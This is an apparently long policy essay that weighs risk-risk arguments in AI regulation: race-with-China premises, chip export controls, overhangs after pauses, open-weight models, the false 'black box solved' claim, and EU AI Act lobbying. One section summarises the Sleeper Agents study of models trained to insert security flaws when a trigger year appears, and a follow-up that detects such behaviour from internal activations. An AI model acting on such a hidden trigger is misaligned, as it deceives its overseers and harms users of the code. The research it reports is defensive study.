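In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety laws, tried to quantify the second premise. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. He summarized all three as requiring the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

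He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed a big company $25 million for the same work, which is about a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion he guessed GPT-6 would cost to train. People at AI companies told him that the real burden would be staff time, complexity and delay, and suggested counting it as 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of laws. With that 2 per cent taken off, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times its size.

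Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2 per cent loss means a delay of three to six days. The estimate is modelled from guesses and private conversations, but even if the delay were ten times longer, it would be no more than about two months.

A rule that makes a developer wait is different, because the developer cannot recover the lost time by spending more. A compulsory three-month review before each release would erase the lead Raschka measured if Chinese companies faced no such review.

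China already had binding rules on generative AI when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. The Chinese rules, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the public to file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". Officials had removed two provisions from the draft, a licensing requirement and a demand that output be accurate, because they wanted the industry to grow.

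It is unclear how much these rules slowed anyone, and Abiri's evidence is mixed. He cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) for the claim that regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. But he also writes that most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks, and that eleven companies had approval less than a month after the rules took effect. By March 2025 China had registered 346 services. Abiri also quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's approach is lenient enough to give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones.

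China's AI rules mainly protect the Party from what a chatbot might say, so they don't show that Beijing would match an American law on catastrophic risk. They do refute the idea that China's developers work without restraint. China also closed much of the gap with the United States while enforcing these rules, though it might have done so faster without them. That progress is hard to reconcile with the view that any pre-release check would make a country lose the AI race.

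The premise is stronger for some laws than for others. Alexander thinks China expects to stay one or two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting them to use sooner in factories, robots and drones. He therefore worries more about Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which in his description makes schools, hospitals and small businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. A compliance cost that a trillion-dollar developer would hardly notice might lead a hospital not to use AI at all. Vance's complaint about small firms and the GDPR raises a similar concern, and the general evidence on compliance costs is relevant to it. But that complaint doesn't apply to a safety law for the largest developers.

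The estimated slowdown from the safety laws of 2025 is small and comes from modelling. Nobody disputes that a long unilateral pause would slow the leader down, but people disagree about what China would do in the meantime.

### One premise, opposite policies on chips

People who agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China disagreed about whether to sell it chips. The US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and commentators asked whether the controls had failed.

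Amodei answered that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek's previous model performed as well as American models seven to ten months older, and he thought its low cost fitted the usual fall in prices. He argued that much more capable AI would need millions of chips, so enforcing the controls was the best way to stop China from matching the United States. That May, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In terms of risk-risk analysis, he was saying that a measure against Chinese AI would strengthen it. Both men had commercial interests in the dispute, since Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and Nvidia had lost a large market.

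Abiri leans towards Huang's view of the controls. He notes that DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the first export rules, and reported a training cost of $6 million, compared with about $100 million for American companies. He concedes that DeepSeek's full costs were probably much higher. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the firms affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But Amodei's argument depends on how many chips a Chinese laboratory can get, and patents are a poor measure of that.

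Alexander argues that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. He says DeepSeek and its rivals relied mostly on American chips, some stockpiled before export controls and some smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. The ratio would fall to 10 with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about 2 if Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips.

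If those ratios are even roughly right, chip sales affect the race far more than safety laws do. Alexander therefore found it odd that some people who warned that safety laws would make America lose the race, including Sacks, also supported selling chips to China. He asked whether anyone who believed that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive would also want America to pass safety rules a hundred times stricter, to get the same benefit. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China.

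Later evidence partly supports both sides. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Huawei, China's main chip maker, produced far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and that its best chips used more energy for the same work. The export controls had not made China self-sufficient, as Huang had feared they would, but they had not kept its models more than months behind either. No one knows how good Chinese models would have been without them, so estimates of the controls' effect on the race still rely on modelling.

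### Whether a faster race makes anyone safer

The third premise has the longest history. Strategists have argued since the Cold War that a country with overwhelming power seldom needs to fight, because no rival would be foolish enough to attack it. Altman and Vance gave serious reasons to fear an authoritarian lead, but the premise also requires that the security gained by developing advanced AI sooner outweigh the danger added by taking fewer precautions.

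Abiri thinks the danger is greater at every stage. In the next few years, he expects unregulated AI to help propagandists and hackers. After that, he fears that models will guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and later still that governments will deploy systems nobody can control or recall. Because new abilities spread so quickly, a country that races to develop a dangerous one also supplies it to its enemies a few months later.

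Abiri's point about the spread of AI also counts against his own remedy. If a terrorist can download a Chinese model as good as last spring's American ones, rules that bind only American companies delay that access by some months. He answers that countries must regulate together, but by his own account neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to. American officials have rejected a global pause because they expect authoritarian rivals to ignore it, and China opposes any framework that might contain its progress.

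Much of this argument depends on whether China is also racing to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little sign that it was, and that American talk of a race could lead it to start. Alexander agrees that China's leaders mostly do not believe in superintelligence, and adds that if they did, they would be unlikely to accept being a year or two behind. Xi Jinping does want China to be strong in AI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and called for mastery of advanced chips, but he also spoke of "unprecedented risks". Those remarks are consistent with either a race to build AI for factories and weapons or interest in a treaty. Pause AI, which makes the most drastic demands of the campaign groups Alexander discusses, wants a treaty that China would have to sign, so "China will win" is an objection only if China would refuse or cheat.

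The best reply to Abiri is that leads are short, but a short one may be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". A few months could matter because AI may speed up its own development. If automated researchers make progress ten times as fast, and one country has them three months before the other, it will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace by the time the second country starts. All the evidence that rivals catch up quickly comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it may not apply once AI does.

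For the argument to hold, the leader also has to turn better software into military or economic power before its lead runs out, although factories and weapons take time to build. It also has to keep the model from being stolen, since a copied model ends the lead at once. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Abiri discusses, China steals an American model. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, so on this point a safety law would help the leader.

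Rapid self-improvement would also increase the target risk, because developers would have less time to check whether each new system was safe before using it to build the next. Aschenbrenner himself asked whether "we manage to avoid self-destruction along the way". People who want to use a lead entirely for speed overlook that it also gives developers time to fix problems. A developer two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a fault and still be first, while one three months ahead cannot. That is a reason to want a larger lead, through export controls or better security, and to be willing to use some of it for such pauses.

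Aschenbrenner and Abiri therefore both rely on models to argue opposite sides of the third premise, and no measurement taken before AI speeds up its own development can settle it. Andreessen can make little use of Aschenbrenner's version. He told Rogan that the question was what kind of world people would be living in 50 years from now, and he dismissed the fear of an AI beyond human control. It is hard to see why a difference of a few months would decide the outcome over 50 years without a sudden acceleration.

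## The claim that restrictions make AI itself more dangerous

Some opponents of restrictions thought AI could be catastrophically dangerous. They argued that a pause or a licensing law would raise the chance of the catastrophe its supporters wanted to prevent. Graham and Wiener would call this a risk offset.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI set out its strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people could find out what went wrong and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". It wanted to avoid leaving developers with only "one shot to get it right". Wildavsky had made much the same argument about the steam engine.

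A developer can release AI in small steps without hurrying, for example by waiting a year between steps. OpenAI's reason for hurrying concerned computing power. In a passage quoted in full in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said that many of its people thought "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" were safest, meaning that AGI should arrive soon and then improve gradually. They thought so partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang".

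A capability overhang is unused potential, such as stockpiled chips, that could produce a sudden jump in AI ability when a pause ends. If developers reach AGI while chips are scarce, they can improve it only as fast as they can get more chips. If they instead pause AI development for ten years while chip makers carry on, they may be able to run the same system on a small cluster of machines, and a much more powerful one soon afterwards.

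One reader on LessWrong disagreed with OpenAI and thought the reverse was true. In early 2023 companies could still have spent far more on computing than they did, so an AGI invented then could have grown quickly. The reader argued that this overhang shrinks as companies approach the limit of what they can buy, so AGI would be safer if it arrived later. Which view is right depends on whether chips or money would limit developers.

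Another reader asked why Altman later sought money for chip factories if he was worried about an overhang. More chips do not create an overhang if developers use them all as they arrive. But OpenAI had counted on scarce computing power to keep the takeoff slow, and new factories would make it less scarce. By the company's own reasoning, the factories would also make any later pause more dangerous, because more chips would accumulate during the pause. The reader suspected that Altman had found the argument after deciding what he wanted to do. That would not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for better evidence than OpenAI's own claims.

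OpenAI made this argument but still allowed for some restraint. In the same document it wrote that the most advanced developers might need independent review before training a system, and might have to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. It also expected to slow down at "critical junctures". Scott Alexander's sceptical Astral Codex Ten post, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compares the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. OpenAI did briefly pause some of its training in 2026, so the promise had some value.

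OpenAI's history also suggests that a developer can be cautious and still learn by releasing models. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and published a smaller one first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed and said that the staged release had been gradual deployment all along.

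### Whether pauses produce overhangs

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimated the size of the overhang. She noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, if a pause stopped AI training but not chip research, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could then use all of that improvement at once.

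At the same rate, chips would deliver about 15 per cent more computation per dollar by the end of the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for. Algorithms improve much faster. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, estimated that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. If that continued during a pause, a threefold gain would build up in six months. Progress would probably slow, however, because researchers could not try their ideas on the largest models. The size of the overhang after a short pause therefore depends mostly on how much algorithm research the pause still allows.

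The research group AI Impacts looked for the same effect in the history of other technologies and found no good example. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023, draws on 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, with several hundred graphs in all. An overhang would appear as steady progress, then a halt caused by something external such as a war or a law, then a burst of growth back to the old trend, driven by an input that had kept improving during the halt.

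The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, and did not really resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the gap. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, though they did not quite regain the trend of the 1920s and 1930s. Hardly anyone was spending money on such cars, and AI Impacts thought somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

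AI Impacts suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely on a fixed day. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. Investors and researchers leave a field that looks likely to stay closed, and not all of them come back. The input may also stop improving. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would slow progress in chips.

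That last reason is open to dispute. In the discussion of *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a critic pointed out that AI hardware grew out of the video game market, and that companies running existing models would keep buying chips during a pause in training. AI might also recover faster than the technologies in the sample because its products are already worth a lot of money. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether a laboratory that stopped would catch up to where it would have been or only resume progress at its old rate, and concluded that the answer was somewhere in between.

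Even if AI development fully catches up after a pause, that does not prove the pause did harm. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* criticizes people for often not saying whether they think an overhang makes a pause dangerous or just less useful than it looks. Suppose developers would have built one generation of AI a year for five years, but instead they stop at the first for four years and then jump to the fifth. AI is never more capable than it would have been without the pause. People get three extra years before anything stronger than the first generation arrives, but the fifth comes no later than it would have, and they get no experience with the second, third and fourth. The pause is harmful only if that lost experience was worth more than the extra time.

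*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends that assumption by arguing that a year during the takeoff is more valuable for safety than a year before it, but concedes that other safety gains from waiting could be larger. OpenAI and Belrose named a mechanism that others could test. The one broad test so far went against them, but it covered technologies that differ from AI. For AI itself, the overhang has only been modelled.

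### Alignment research during a pause

Belrose had two further reasons to think a pause would backfire. The first was that it would hinder alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to try a method, see how it fails and correct it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align "pretty well". She didn't count "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to say harmful things, as evidence against this, since even the best people can be manipulated.

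Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose model to study, and produced mostly philosophy and small experiments. She considered much of this work useless or misleading, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the field at the time, had since admitted failure. But researchers in a new pause would have GPT-4 to study, and the earlier researchers had nothing like it. The comparison shows that alignment research needs real models, but not that it needs a new and stronger one every year.

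Belrose's most original argument was that AI systems are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Nobody has that kind of access to a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers train a network with gradient descent, a procedure that works out how to change each number so that the network does slightly better, makes the changes, and does this over and over. Belrose argued that a secret plan to kill people would not help a model score well, so gradient descent would detect it and "almost surely" weaken it.

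A reader of her essay proposed building a model that betrays people and measuring how much further training it takes to remove the habit. Hubinger and colleagues published a similar experiment in January 2024, in *Sleeper Agents*, which Ball cites. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Gradient descent corrects what a model does in training, so it has little to correct when the model misbehaves only under conditions absent from that training. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop such habits by themselves, but it does count against "almost surely".

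A follow-up by Anthropic in April 2024 gave Belrose's argument more support. A simple statistical test on the model's internal numbers could detect when it was about to misbehave, and such a test requires access to those numbers. However, neither experiment used a model stronger than GPT-4, so a pause at that level would not have prevented either one.

Belrose also argued that a pause would shift work to less careful people. She assumed that only some Western countries would pause. Researchers who cared least about safety would then join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely. Other governments would see a chance to leap ahead, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Her critics said she was attacking a crude version of the proposal, since many supporters saw a national pause as a stopgap toward an international one. Belrose replied that calling it a stopgap would not bring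 about an international pause, and asked whether they would still want a national pause if an international one never came.

Whether researchers would leave for less careful employers abroad is a good question for anyone who wants one country to pause alone, but it is harder to say how much work would move. Research clusters are difficult to rebuild, and when American rules made nuclear power stations too expensive to build, reactor design did not simply flourish elsewhere. AI research is easier to do remotely, though. Belrose based her predictions on how governments and people have behaved before, and said that some of them were probably wrong. She did not estimate how many researchers would leave or how much less careful their new employers would be.

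### Open models as a protection

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in July 2024 that AI is safer when anyone can download it. Meta had just released its large model Llama 3.1 this way. He wrote in his letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, and that if good AI is widespread, large institutions can use it to hold smaller bad actors in check. According to TIME, he also wrote that open release would keep power out of "the hands of a small number of companies". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known scientific advocate of open models, had submitted *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) when he represented the company at a Senate hearing. Supporters of open models used similar arguments against California's SB 1047.

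If this argument is right, a law that discourages open release removes a protection. Part of it can be checked by comparing the number of faults outsiders find in open models with the number found in closed ones, or by comparing how much each kind is misused. Zuckerberg made neither comparison. Critics quoted by TIME replied that open models had already led to harms such as deepfakes.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can recall an open model. A company that finds a fault in a closed model can fix it for every user the same day, but a fault in an open model stays in thousands of downloaded copies, so trial and error works less well. Ball, who values open models, wrote that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor what they do with it. He judged in 2025 that the benefits of the best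 open models probably outweighed the added risk, but thought this might change with the next generation.

Zuckerberg soon hedged, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. After a period with a proprietary model, Muse Spark, Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with Glimmer, a smaller series trained on the larger model's answers, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Keeping the strongest model closed and releasing a weaker one is closer to what *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends, that developers base each model's openness on tests of how dangerous it is. The paper found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision.

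Zuckerberg's new essay focused on power. He called it "inherently problematic" to think that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied by asking what made Meta think anyone could control something so much smarter than people. Giving everyone a copy of an AI may stop one company from dominating the rest, but it doesn't help if nobody can control the AI.

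### The "black box" statement

People can see what ordinary open-source software does by reading its code, but they learn almost nothing from reading an AI model's weights, which are billions of numbers. This "black box" problem weakens the argument that openness makes models safe. In 2023 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told two governments that the problem no longer existed.

In a letter to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the firm acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often mention the black box problem, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". The If Anyone Builds It page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the sentence in full and reports that the firm told the US president the same thing. The page accompanies a book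 by two leading advocates of stopping AI development, so its writers had good reason to publicise the mistake, but several of the people they quote against the firm do not share their politics.

Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of AI models, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, later admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen had all signed the statement to the president. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" it and that the line was "clearly incorrect", though he did not much care about the issue. According to If Anyone Builds It, there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

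Research at the time did not support the statement. In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 did. Only about a thousand of the explanations scored well when the researchers tested them, and GPT-2 was already four years old. That October Anthropic broke down the workings of a tiny single-layer model into parts that people could understand. This was an advance, but no one had done anything comparable for a commercial model.

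Researchers have since learned more about how models work. In late 2024 the laboratory Transluce investigated why a small Llama model rated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. It found activity in parts of the network associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. When it suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model gave the correct answer. In March 2025 Anthropic traced chains of reasoning inside one of its commercial models, and reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledged that year that the field did not understand its models. So did Ball, an opponent of central regulation, who wrote that researchers do not fully "(or even, arguably mostly)" understand how AI systems work.

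The firm told legislators that people could follow a model's logic, and offered this as a reason not to worry. Most claims about AI policy are predictions that take years to check, but this one described the present, and it was false. Belrose's white-box argument does not depend on the firm's claim. She said that developers can read and change every number in a model, which is true, and that training can improve a model without anyone understanding it.

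### Licences and incumbents

Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power applies to licensing too. If start-ups must pay as much as Google for a licence to train advanced models, they will drop out, and a few large companies will control the technology with fewer outsiders to check their work. Regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public, would make this worse. Investors made this argument to the Lords inquiry, and the committee seems to have received it well. Air Street Press, the publication of an investor who gave evidence, summarised the committee's February 2024 report as a call to reject "safety panic" and regulatory capture.

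Ball gave a more careful version of the argument. He wrote that a regulator tends to defer to the companies it regulates because they know more than it does, even when nobody is corrupt. But he observed that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worried more about others who stand to lose business to AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI's work. Such limits would delay the benefits of AI, but it's hard to see how they would make AI more dangerous.

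His point about thresholds is easier to test. Laws on frontier AI often apply to any model above a fixed size. Because computing gets cheaper, a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will cover small ones in a few years. Anyone can check this by counting the companies above the threshold each year. Legislators can avoid the problem by regulating large companies instead of large models, as Ball recommends. SB 53 partly does this by requiring only large developers to publish a safety framework. A few companies already build all the most advanced systems because training them is so expensive, so a law that applies only to those companies does little to concentrate the industry further.

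Ball proposed oversight by private bodies, licensed by the government and competing with one another. They would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. He thought government agencies were slow to adopt new technology and likely to be short of money. His example was the office that enforces the chip export controls, which still relied on outdated computer systems. Certifiers who compete for customers may be tempted to go easy on them, so his plan includes safeguards against lowering standards to win business. His argument for private certifiers relies on economic models of how regulators behave, and is more about who should restrict AI than whether anyone should.

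### What it would take to enforce a halt

Belrose opposed even a pause that every country joined. She thought that a world authority strong enough to enforce one would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny", which she counted as an existential catastrophe. Supporters of strict controls on AI chips often answer that governments already control uranium without tyranny. But large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody knows a technical way to detect the dangerous uses without monitoring everyone else's too. With many democracies weakening, whoever ran the controls might also use them to stay in power.

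However, advanced chips are physical objects and among the hardest things in the world to make. Only a handful of companies make them, so governments can track them much more easily than software. Governments have also restricted several frightening technologies for decades, including biological weapons and human cloning, without building a police state, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty on biological weapons.

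The longer a halt lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement has to be. To stop the largest training runs for six months, inspectors would have to visit only a few well-known companies. But suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today (an invented number). At Belrose's rate of improvement, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power in ten years, so 6,250 new chips at today's price per chip would be enough. Better algorithms would lower the figure further, and inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller buildings. The danger of tyranny is therefore a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it has little force against a six-month pause and none against a law that makes a company publish its safety plans.

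## The campaign against the EU AI Act

In Brussels, companies used these arguments against the text of a specific law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and organised it around what people use AI for. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and regulates others as "high-risk". The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, marks exams, decides who gets a loan or helps a robot perform surgery. Anyone who sells such a system has to manage its risks, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it.

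The final Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document each model, explain it to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* suggests that the United States could copy the rules on incidents and security. No developer needs a licence to release a model, so these duties add expense and staff work but no fixed waiting period.

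### Altman's warning and OpenAI's private paper

Legislators were still deciding how to treat general-purpose models when Altman visited London on 24 May 2023. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk, and said there were "technical limits to what's possible". In the remarks Perrigo quotes, he did not name a requirement that OpenAI could not meet.

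Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, said the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). A day later Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". DW (2023) also quotes him saying that the draft would overregulate, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". His warning that Europeans would lose OpenAI's products is hard to assess, because he would also decide whether to withdraw them.

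OpenAI had made a more careful case in private. In September 2022, it sent EU officials a seven-page paper, which *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public the following June. The company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Two of the paper's requests relied on risk-risk arguments.

The draft Act exempted a developer from the high-risk duties if its instructions forbade high-risk uses, unless it had reason to think that people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI pointed out that a developer could keep its exemption by not looking for misuse, so the rule might encourage companies to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". It proposed exempting developers that forbid high-risk uses, check regularly for misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

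OpenAI's other argument was that the draft would delay safety fixes, such as changes to keep up with new forms of hate speech, because it required a new assessment whenever a company substantially modified a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted to exempt safety changes that nobody could reasonably expect to do harm. In a footnote, it conceded that the requirement might not apply to OpenAI itself, which mainly supplied general-purpose systems, but said it could slow down anyone who built a high-risk product on them. Both arguments were predictions based on the wording of the draft, which anyone could check, but OpenAI did not estimate how long an assessment would delay a fix.

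OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version of the Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and it set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Legislators also dropped an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its writing could pass for a person's. They added an exemption for systems that only help people make decisions, which OpenAI had sought for tools that draft job advertisements and exam questions. They did not exempt safety fixes as such, but under the final Act a developer needs no new assessment for changes it planned for in the initial assessment. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much influence OpenAI had.

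Eight days before his remark in London, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. That is a little unfair, because in its paper OpenAI offered to make checks for misuse a condition of the exemption. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the Act's goals. It is also consistent to want licences for the most powerful systems and think that GPT-3 needs none. But in the paper OpenAI objected to default high-risk status for all of its general-purpose systems, and proposed no level of capability at which stricter rules should begin.

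### The executives' letter

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives published an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the EU's other institutions. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) reports that they included the heads of Renault and Siemens. LeCun and the three founders of Mistral AI, a French start-up then about two months old, also signed. Most signatories ran companies that would use AI rather than develop it, such as Carrefour and Danone.

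The letter's signatories warned that the Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", its ability to do without foreign technology. They expected heavy compliance costs and legal liability to drive innovative companies abroad and investors out of European AI, leaving Europe less productive than the United States. They gave no figures for any of these effects and named no company that planned to move.

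The executives also wrote that "we know very little about the real risks", business models or applications of generative AI, and concluded that the law should state only broad principles and leave the rest to an expert regulator. But if so little was known about the risks or business models, nobody could know that the costs would be disproportionate to them. The executives still wanted the authorities to enforce a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before the release of new models. The final Act requires labels, as well as tests of the most powerful models.

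### Mistral, Cédric O and the three governments

One of the letter's organisers was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and now led Mistral's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that while in office he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since the Parliament did not add its duties for foundation models until 2023, but his interests had also changed. The group also reported that France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and that his shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. PYMNTS reported that the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral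 of trying to weaken the Act.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses and leave the "engine" alone. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, he compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and not the language. The comparison holds for harms that depend on the use, such as an unfair hiring tool. It is weaker for dangerous abilities that a model acquires in training, such as being able to explain how to make a pathogen, because C has no equivalent. A small company that builds on someone else's model also cannot see the training data or repair the model, so if the law places no duties on the developer, nobody able to fix such a fault is required to.

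The French and German governments adopted much the same position, and Italy joined them. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and it argued in its lobbying papers for regulating only applications. That November, the three governments' paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct and failed to correct the breaches.

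The three governments said unnecessary burdens would hinder Europe's ability to innovate, and they wanted European companies to carry European values into the global race. Their paper gives no evidence of how large the burden would be. In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". The two sides therefore disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether those requirements should be enforceable.

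After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding rules, backed by fines, and on extra duties for the most powerful models. The three governments had opposed both. But the rules were lighter than the Parliament's version, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that most of that version's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, had been dropped. It said GPT-4 was then the only system above the threshold for the extra duties. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was "fine".

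In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The deal weakens the claim that sparing Mistral from regulation would make Europe independent of American companies, but it does not prove bad faith, since a start-up needs computers and customers.

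### Whether companies left

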